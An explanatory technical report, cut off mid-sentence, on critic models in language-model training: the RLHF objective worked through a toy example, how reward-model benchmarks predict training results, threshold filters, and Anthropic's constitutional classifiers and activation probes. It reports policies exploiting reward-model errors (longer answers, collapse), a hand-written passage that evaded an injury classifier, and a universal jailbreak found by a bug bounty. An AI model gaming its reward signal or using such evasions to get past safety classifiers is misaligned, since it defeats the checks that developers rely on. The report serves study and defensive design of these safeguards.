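# Critic models in language-model training: as a fine-tuning signal, as a term in the loss, or as a filter at generation time

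## What a critic is and where it can enter

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to what might come next. A critic is a second model that reads such text and scores it or comments on it. Developers use critics because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down a rule for good answers, and a critic trained on those choices can score millions of new answers. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT, which uses the critic's scores to adjust the language model's weights. The same critic can also filter finished answers, influence the choice of words during generation, or supply a term in the loss that the model minimises on ordinary training text. These uses differ in when they require extra computation and in how they fail.

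Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the part of the answer written so far (the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this loop in reinforcement learning terms: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and appending the token gives the next state. Only the reward is missing. A paragraph of advice doesn't end in a win or a loss as a game of Go does, so someone has to construct the reward from data, and a critic can supply it.

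In the same vocabulary, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. "Policy" here always means the model whose output someone wants to improve, and "reference model" means that policy before the critic influenced it.

A toy case is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model can give only three answers.

| Answer | First token | Reference probability | Critic's score |
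|---|---|---|---|
| A | `x` | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | `y` | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | `y` | 0.1 | 2 |

Letters in typewriter face are tokens, and the italic $y$ in the formulas below stands for a whole answer. The model starts with `x` seven times in ten and with `y` otherwise. After `y`, it continues with B two times in three and with C otherwise. Its average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, which is low because the answer with the highest score is also the rarest.

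### What the word covers

In reinforcement learning, "critic" traditionally means a value function, a model that scores unfinished work, so training can be called "without a critic" even when a reward model scores every sample. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, uses the term this way when it describes one algorithm as having no critic network. This report uses a broader sense, which is more useful for comparing methods. A critic here is any learned model that scores or comments on a language model's output, including a value function. The survey uses "reward model" in a similarly broad sense, but also includes fixed rules and tools such as compilers. These can fill the same place in a pipeline (DeepSeek-R1 was trained on rules for accuracy and format), but they are not critics in the sense used here because they are not learned models.

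A reward model gives a finished answer one number. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert that appeared in print in July 2026, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer to its last internal state, and train it on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. The standard training loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability

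$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores in the toy case come from such a model, they predict that a judge would pick C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and scores of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same predictions.

Safety classifiers estimate only the probability that a text belongs to a prohibited category, such as instructions for building a weapon. They learn from labelled examples and don't need comparisons. Developers typically block text that scores above a set threshold. The RLHF Book points out that a classification model can also replace the reward model in training.

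Verifiers estimate correctness, mostly in mathematics and code, and have two main designs. An outcome reward model learns from solutions, each labeled right or wrong by its final answer. At every token, it estimates the probability that the solution will end up right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual reasoning steps. The two can disagree without either being wrong, because a valid step may not lead to a solution, and bad reasoning sometimes produces the correct answer.

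A value function scores a prefix by the reward expected once the answer is complete. In the toy case, the prefix `x` can only lead to A, so its value is 0. The prefix `y` has a value of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2, or about 1.33. An outcome reward model also produces a number at every token, but the RLHF Book explains that the two learn from different targets. The outcome model's labels are fixed in advance, while the value of a prefix depends on which policy will finish the answer. If training makes C more likely after `y`, the value of `y` rises even though the prefix and the reward model are unchanged.

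Some critics write prose. Wu calls them generative reward models. They are commonly general-purpose language models prompted to judge an answer ("LLM-as-a-judge"), though developers sometimes train models specially for the job. A comment that the third step divides by zero carries more information than a score of 2 out of 5, and the policy can use it to revise the answer. Training algorithms that need a number require extra processing, so some designs output both a critique and a score. The accuracy of these models as judges is less settled. Wu reports that they have grown more popular because they can draw on the abilities of reasoning models, but popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, and the RLHF Book finds that they tend to trail conventional reward models on the benchmarks built for reward models.

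### Points of entry

A critic can enter at four places.

| Point of entry | What the critic scores | Do the policy's weights change? | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | Complete answers from the policy | No | At every request: extra answers to generate, and a critic call for each |
| Next-token choice | The prefix, or the prefix plus each candidate continuation | No | At every request, repeatedly within one answer |
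| Fine-tuning signal | Samples that the policy produces for training | Yes | During training: sampling, scoring and updating |
| Loss term | Given training text, or the policy's predictions on it | Yes | During training, or before it if the scores can be computed in advance |

The first two rows cover generation-time use, in which the critic acts while the policy produces answers and the policy's weights don't change. Wu divides the stages slightly differently, with a separate "post-inference" stage in which the model revises an answer using feedback. This revision belongs in the first row, since the critic works on a finished answer and no weights change. Every row also requires work beforehand to obtain the critic.

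The last column matters a good deal in practice. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest critic score. With ten answers per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 58 seconds per response on a single graphics card, compared with 6.5 seconds for ordinary generation. Generating the ten answers in parallel would narrow that gap, but each request would still need the extra computation. Using the critic in training moves that computation to before deployment. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with early RLHF, involves four large models: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value function. Once training ends, the developer can serve the policy alone.

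The two training rows are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because reinforcement learning also minimises a loss. Policy-gradient training, which makes high-scoring samples more likely, starts from an objective to maximise, and programmers put a minus sign in front of it. In its simplest form the loss on an answer $y$ is

$$L(y) = -\,w(y)\,\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for the answer and $w(y)$ is a weight computed from the critic's score. Now take a fixed dataset, have the critic score each text in it, and weight the ordinary training loss by the result. The formula is the same, character for character. What has changed is where $y$ came from.

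OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a teaching guide, warns that the reinforcement-learning loss is not a loss function in the usual supervised sense. Its gradient equals the policy gradient only when the data come from the current policy. After an update, the old samples no longer represent the model, so the algorithm has to draw new ones. PPO takes a few more steps on each batch by correcting for the difference between the old and new probabilities.

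The line between a fine-tuning signal and a loss term is a convention, and it is most useful to draw it by where the text comes from. A critic supplies a fine-tuning signal when it judges the policy's own samples and so decides how the weights change. A critic that weights, gates or adds to the loss on given text is a loss term. The code sometimes doesn't reflect this distinction. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates answers, the critic discards the poor ones, and the model trains on the rest with an ordinary next-token loss. The critic still supplies a fine-tuning signal here, because it judges the policy's own samples. If it instead discards documents from a web crawl before training, it is a loss term, because it gates the loss on given text.

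The source of the text also affects the risk that training will exploit the critic's errors. A policy that trains on its own samples can drift towards text unlike anything in the critic's training data, and it will do so precisely when the critic scores such text too highly. A fixed dataset may contain texts that the critic misjudges, but the policy cannot add more of them.

### The distribution to aim for

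What should the policy's answers look like once the critic has had its effect? "As high-scoring as possible" is a poor reply, because the critic is only a proxy. Pushing its score too far brings on over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the reference model. For a fixed prompt, let $r(y)$ be the critic's score, $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference probability and $p(y)$ the new probability of answer $y$. The objective, which the RLHF Book and Li and colleagues both take as the standard formulation of RLHF, is to choose $p$ so as to maximise

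$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the log of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Because the average is over the new distribution, the penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability on answers that the reference model almost never gives. Swapping the arguments to get $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p)$ generally gives a different number. In practice, training code estimates the penalty by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, rather than summing over all answers.

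The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from that model to increase the score.

The best $p$ has a closed form, and the derivation is short. First put both parts of the objective under one sum:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

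Next define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logs gives $\log p_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta = \log p^*(y) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the bracket leaves

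$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so the unique optimum is $p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$.

For the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the three products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.700, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Their sum is $Z$ = 1.983, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the target.

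| Answer | Reference probability | Critic's score | Target probability at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.274 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.373 |

The mean score rises from 0.4 to 1.02, at a KL divergence of 0.335. The objective is therefore 1.02 − 0.335, or about 0.684, which agrees with $\log Z$. Always answering C would achieve the maximum score of 2, but its KL divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.30, and the objective comes out at −0.30. That is worse than leaving the reference model alone, which scores 0.4 with no penalty. (With the arguments of the divergence reversed, the distance between target and reference would be 0.284.)

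Lowering $\beta$ raises both the target's mean score and its KL divergence. At $\beta = 2$ the mean score is 0.67 and the divergence is 0.07. At $\beta = 0.5$ the mean score is 1.62, C has a probability of 0.71, and the divergence is 1.21. Each gain in score requires more divergence than the last. The first 0.62 points, up to the target at $\beta = 1$, require 0.335 of divergence, and the next 0.60 require a further 0.88.

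In this formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing because it cancels in $Z$, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that suits one critic may be far too low or too high for another. The reference model also strongly affects the result. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion must score about 21 points higher to become as likely as an answer that the reference model gives almost every time. If an answer's reference probability is zero, no finite score can make it possible.

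None of this requires changing the weights. $p^*$ is a distribution of answers, so it can be the target of a generation-time method as well as of a training run. Li and colleagues combine a small preference-tuned model with a large unmodified one, and prove that the combination samples from the same $p^*$ that is the target of RLHF training on the large model. The proof assumes that the small model has reached its own optimum exactly, which they acknowledge is hard to check.

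Not every method targets $p^*$. Best-of-n has no $\beta$, and the RLHF Book notes that much recent training for reasoning drops the KL penalty. Loss terms fit this target least well. Weighting each text by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ leads to $p^*$ only if the texts are samples from the reference model. On any other dataset, the same weights tilt that dataset's distribution instead. $p^*$ is still a good standard for comparing methods, because it gives the highest possible mean score at a given KL divergence from the reference model.

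For a real model, $Z$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Sampling from the target one token at a time runs into the same problem at the first token. In the toy case, a generator would have to start with `y` with probability 0.647 instead of 0.3, and computing that probability requires the scores of answers it has not generated yet.

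## Choosing and testing a critic for its intended use

The toy case takes the critic's scores as given. In practice, a developer has to train a critic or pick an existing one, and a critic that works well in one role can be useless in another.

### What each use demands

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer from several that one model gave to one prompt, so only the order of the critic's scores matters. It would return the same answer if the critic scored three answers 0, 0.1 and 50 instead of 0, 1 and 2.

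A filter that compares each answer's score with a fixed threshold needs calibrated scores, not just a correct ranking. For example, of the answers that a safety classifier scores at 0.2, about one in five should break the rule. The developer also needs to know how many harmful answers score below the threshold, which overall accuracy doesn't show. If 1% of answers are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything misses all of them but is still 99% accurate.

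Steering happens in the middle of an answer, so the critic has to score prefixes. A reward model trained only on finished answers won't necessarily give the prefix `y` its value of 1.33. Value functions learn these values from how sampled answers turn out.

A critic used for fine-tuning needs to stay accurate as the policy changes, including on answers the policy rarely gives at the start. The differences between its scores also matter, because they determine how strongly each update changes the policy.

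A critic used in a loss term must reliably score the training text itself, which may be web pages or code and look nothing like the chat answers that most reward models are trained on. It often has to score each segment separately, because a long document can contain one bad paragraph and still be mostly good. Because the text is fixed, people can check the critic on a sample of it before training starts.

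### Training on pairs

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a judge preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the judge preferred C to B. Their scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of 0.73, as before, so the loss is 0.31. The gradient pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the gap were 3, the probability would be 0.95 and the strength only 0.05, so training has little effect on pairs that the critic already separates correctly. If the judge had preferred B with the original scores, the loss would be 1.31 and the gradient would push the scores in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.73.

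Each pair shares a prompt, so the loss stays the same if the critic adds 5 to the score of every answer about cookery and subtracts 5 from the score of every answer about tax. Those shifts also wouldn't change which answer best-of-n selects for a prompt. But a filter with one threshold would pass bad recipes and block good tax advice, so anyone who wants to filter with such a critic must first calibrate it against absolute labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

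### Types of critic and the price of a call

| Critic | Labels it learns from | Output | Work per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Pairs with the better answer marked | One number per answer | One pass over prompt and answer |
| Classifier | Single texts marked by category | A probability | One pass, often through a small model |
| Step-level critic | A mark for each step | One number per step | One pass over a finished answer, or one call per step during generation |
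| Critique-writing critic | Preferences, sometimes with written critiques | Text, then a verdict or number | One pass over the input, then one more for each token it writes |

A language model reads a text in parallel but writes token by token, so a 300-token critique adds about 300 successive steps to the call. A scalar reward model can rank 16 answers in 16 calls. A critic that only compares two answers needs 120 calls to compare every pair, or 240 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

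A larger critic also costs more to run, but saving money with a small one can make training worse. In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s experiments (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher, though results on code hardly differed.

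Labels for single steps are expensive, and developers often get them from another model. *RLAnything* (2026) tests a step-level critic for computer-use tasks by comparing the critic's predictions with the final outcome, which software can verify. It also compares the critic's step scores with the majority vote of eight evaluations by a stronger model, so "accuracy" on steps means agreement with that model.

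Critics that write critiques take more compute, so they need to judge better to justify their use. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes Critic-RM, which needs no stronger model as a teacher. A language model first writes several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score. The developers discard critiques whose scores contradict the human preference for that pair, and refine the rest by summarising or ranking them. They then train one model both to write critiques and to predict a continuous reward from an answer and its critique, gradually shifting the weight from the first task to the second. Accuracy on preference benchmarks rose by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges. This gain is useful for a critic that ranks fixed answers, but the evidence on whether it carries over to training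 is less encouraging.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

The most direct evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the critic must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. To test whether benchmark scores predict how well a critic selects answers, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard evaluations. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The linear correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

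They also trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Four of these are enough to see what happened.

| Reward model | Built from | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| No. 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| No. 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| No. 12 | Tulu 8B SFT, with preferences deliberately flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

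The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can't be compared. On the tasks in the PPO column, the policy scored 54.1 before training. Critic 13 was the best of the 17 at selection but produced almost no improvement in training. Critic 9 was much worse at selection but raised the policy's score by six points.

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning. Above about 50, differences in score no longer predicted how well a critic would work in training. The nine critics in that range that matched the policy in both model family and training prompts all produced policies scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatch between critic and policy. All three critics built from Llama Instruct did badly in PPO, while two built from Tulu but trained on a different set of prompts produced policies with intermediate scores of 57.0 and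 58.5. They recommend applying a high-scoring critic's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the critic itself. The pattern is clear, but it comes from a single starting policy.

Later work on more policies also casts doubt on using benchmarks to choose a critic. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. The rank correlation between a critic's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the prompts used for training.

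Benchmarks don't always predict selection results well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether critics can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two rival benchmarks it compares against do worse. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to general-purpose critics on standard tasks.

A critic that judges responses accurately can still train a policy badly, even if it writes out its reasons before scoring. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two such critics, with 87.9% and 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench 2, to train separate copies of the same policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly more accurate critic collapsed, while the other kept improving on outside tests. On RewardBench 2, 37% of the correct verdicts from the collapsed run's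 critic rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, such as praise for bullet points when the real difference was empathy, compared with 20% for the other critic.

This is a plausible cause, since a policy can learn to supply bullet points. But the comparison involves only two critics, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match. As one would expect, Gemini 3 Pro also scored best on this measure. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from human feedback instead. A language model turns the feedback on each pair into a checklist of three to seven points, then counts how many the critique recovers.

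*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that output only "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The evaluator that rated the policies was an answer-only model too, and may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. A follow-up with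 a different evaluator was inconclusive.

### How a critic can pass for selection and fail for training

We can add a fourth answer, D, to the toy case. It is worthless, but the critic gives it a score of 12, and the reference model produces it once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-4 sampling will draw D for about one prompt in 2,500, and the critic will pick correctly on the rest. A test on a few hundred of the model's own answers will probably miss the error.

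Fine-tuning with the same scores at $\beta = 1$ gives D a weight of 0.0001 × $e^{12}$, or about 16.3, in the target distribution, against 1.98 for the other three answers together. D's probability rises to 89%, an increase by a factor of nearly 9,000, whereas best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a bound that combines the critic's error on its own training data with a coefficient that grows as the policy's answers move away from that data.

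*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports on three reward models that performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling on 500 prompts. When each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, two of the three policies quickly got worse as they exploited their reward models' errors.

Training can also fail when a critic ranks answers correctly but gives the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that progress is slow when the critic barely separates the answers that the policy is likely to give, as measured by the variance of the score over the policy's answers. This variance is 0.44 in the toy case without D. For a policy that answers A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, the same critic gives a variance of 0.05. The ranking is still perfect, but almost every sample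 gets the same score, so a critic that suits one policy can fail with another.

Shang and colleagues show that some critic errors help training. In their simplified model, without a KL penalty, the push on each answer equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose answers A, B and C have correct scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy gives them with probabilities 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The average score is 0.22, so the push on B is 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156, while the push on C is only 0.01 × 1.78 ≈ 0.018. Training moves the policy towards B, the mediocre answer, where it can stay for a long time. A less accurate critic that scored B at 0 would move the policy towards C instead.

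It isn't clear how critic 13 failed. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so a result just above the starting score could mean that the policy never learned much or that it improved briefly and then declined.

### Testing before use

Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs comes first because it requires the fewest resources of any test. It is good for rejecting critics but poor at ranking the rest. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps between critics on leaderboards.

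The next test compares the critic's judgments with those of people or a trusted checker on the policy's own samples, using prompts from the intended use. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports using the policy's own samples with evidence from training. Critics trained on other models' answers improved on validation data of the same kind but brought no improvement on the final tasks.

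Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found less benefit from testing critics on the policy's own answers. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and treated each in turn as the ground truth. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. With accuracy measured on the policy's own answers, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. But their critics all started from the same model as the policy and differed mainly in random label noise, so there was little mismatch for the test to detect. Using more answers per prompt helped more in their experiments, even with the same annotation budget.

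In a small best-of-n trial, the critic then picks from, say, 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and people or a held-out critic compare its picks with answers drawn at random from the same sets. The prompts should be ones the policy sometimes gets wrong. Malik and colleagues rejected stronger generators for their trial because too many of the 16 answers were already correct, which left the critics little to choose between. For a filter, the equivalent trial counts misses and false alarms at the planned threshold, and for a loss term it checks scores on segments of the actual dataset.

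Critic 13 would have passed the best-of-n trial with the highest score, so a critic meant for fine-tuning also needs a short training run, with an independent check on the answers as they change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports one such check, which used an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge was calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen. It scored 25,600 samples per run while a small Qwen model trained on its rewards. The judge's average reward never rose above the Qwen model's real accuracy, so in these runs the model did not learn to inflate its score. Most uses of a critic have no answer key, so the check has to come from people or from a held-out critic, which makes errors of its own.

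## Filtering and selecting finished answers

The simplest way to use a critic is to have it judge answers after the policy finishes them. The software can then reject an answer, pick the best of several, or send one back to the policy with comments. The policy's weights don't change, so a developer can replace or remove the critic without retraining the policy.

### Rejecting answers below a threshold

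A threshold filter has four steps.

1. The policy writes a complete answer.
2. The critic scores it.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the software returns the answer.
4. If not, the software either refuses or asks the policy for another draw, up to a fixed limit.

For a safety classifier, where a high score means danger, the comparison is reversed. Redrawing makes sense when the policy can answer the same prompt acceptably on another try. When the prompt asks for something prohibited, refusing is safer, because other draws will probably break the rule too, and each one could be a violation that the critic fails to detect.

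Let $a$ be the probability that one draw passes. If the software redraws without limit, it needs $1/a$ draws on average, and it returns each passing answer with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y)/a$. In the toy case, a threshold of 1 passes B and C, so $a$ = 0.3 and the average is 3.3 draws. The software then returns B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time, for a mean score of 1.33. With a limit of four draws, it would have nothing to return 24% of the time.

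Each passing answer becomes $1/a$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the reference model is $\log(1/a)$, or 1.20 here. This is the smallest divergence possible for a distribution that excludes the rejected answers, so a threshold is an efficient way to enforce a rule. It is less efficient at raising the average score, because it scales up every passing answer equally, whatever its score. At almost the same divergence, the target distribution $p^*$ reaches a mean score of 1.62 by favouring C over B.

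If a fraction $h$ of draws break the rule, and the critic misses a fraction $q$ of those and accepts a fraction $a$ of all draws, then a fraction $hq/a$ of the accepted answers break the rule. A stricter threshold lowers $q$, but it also lowers $a$, so the developer needs more draws for each accepted answer.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) tested how reliable a strict threshold could be. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected any continuation that introduced or worsened a physical injury. The rule was arbitrary but easy for people to check. The researchers made the threshold as strict as they could without raters noticeably preferring unfiltered text, which meant rejecting any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an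 injury.

On randomly sampled stories, the baseline classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences. Injurious sentences made up about 2.4% of the sample, and the classifier passed about 70% of random sentences, so the formula gives 0.024 × (2/2,447) / 0.7, or about 0.003%. Ziegler and colleagues got the same figure from a more careful estimate that weights each prompt by the number of draws it needs. With only two misses, the 95% interval ran from zero to 0.007%.

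The classifier rejected about 30% of randomly sampled sentences but 50–60% of those the model proposed during redrawing, because difficult prompts account for more of the draws. If half of all prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 30%, the average rejection rate is 40%. But the easy prompts need 1.1 draws each and the difficult ones 3.3, so 55% of all draws fail.

Raters preferred the unfiltered text only about 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen the threshold to produce roughly this result, so the final comparison mostly confirms that they set it correctly. They also noted that developers who find redrawing too slow could fine-tune the generator against the classifier instead.

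The team later regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Injuries still got through on random prompts, and extra training on examples that had fooled the classifier did not measurably reduce that rate. The classifier also still missed some blatant injuries. After the paper came out, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies violently but to which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain against deliberate attacks came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the training examples. Better training choices might have given a better result, so the team did not conclude that the approach was hopeless. The 0.003% figure applies to ordinary prompts and does not show how well the filter would work against someone looking for gaps.

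### Filters in deployed systems

Anthropic's filters for Claude have to withstand people who deliberately look for gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. One classifier reads the prompt. Another scores the response after every token, and the software stops the response once the score crosses a threshold. This second classifier can only stop an answer and never influences which token comes next. Because the user may already have seen the opening words, the software cannot generate a replacement without the user noticing. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

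Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attempts to extract prohibited information while staying within limits on false alarms. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The resulting system blocked 95% of the attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model cost 23.7% more. The increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

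These figures describe an updated version, not the prototype that outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break. The prototype refused many more harmless requests and used more computation. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports similar robustness for the updated version, but on synthetic evaluations. A bug bounty programme later found one universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a domain, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

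*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the original system's two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and response together, because some responses look harmless without the prompt. This increased the computation needed by half. To reduce it, the researchers used a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so that classifier can be both lightweight and oversensitive. In the final version, a linear probe that reads the main model's internal state does the screening.

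| System | Classifier compute, relative to the earlier system | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

For the last row, the researchers ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 110 escalated exchanges for each one flagged. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

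The paper contrasts its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is smaller in its table, where the researchers' implementation of the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries. Two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. The final version's large improvement is in how much compute it uses.

The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. Because they found only one, the 95% interval for the new rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand queries, above the 0.019 measured for the earlier system.

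### Classifiers that reuse the model's computation

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

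In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers on prompts about biological weapons. Their best low-compute probe performed better than a classifier that needed 2% of the main model's compute and worse than one that needed 9%. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, sharing all the earlier layers, and it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed 25% of the main model's compute. They estimated that the probe needs 0.1% of the main model's compute and the retrained layer about 4%, but these figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

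When a probe averages its token scores over a long text, a short harmful passage can barely raise the average. If five tokens score 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the average is only 0.36. The probe can instead use the peak of a moving average, which is 0.675 here if the newest token gets half the weight.

Scoring a response while the model is still writing it raises a further problem, because the training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to say something harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave the loss at token $t$ the weight

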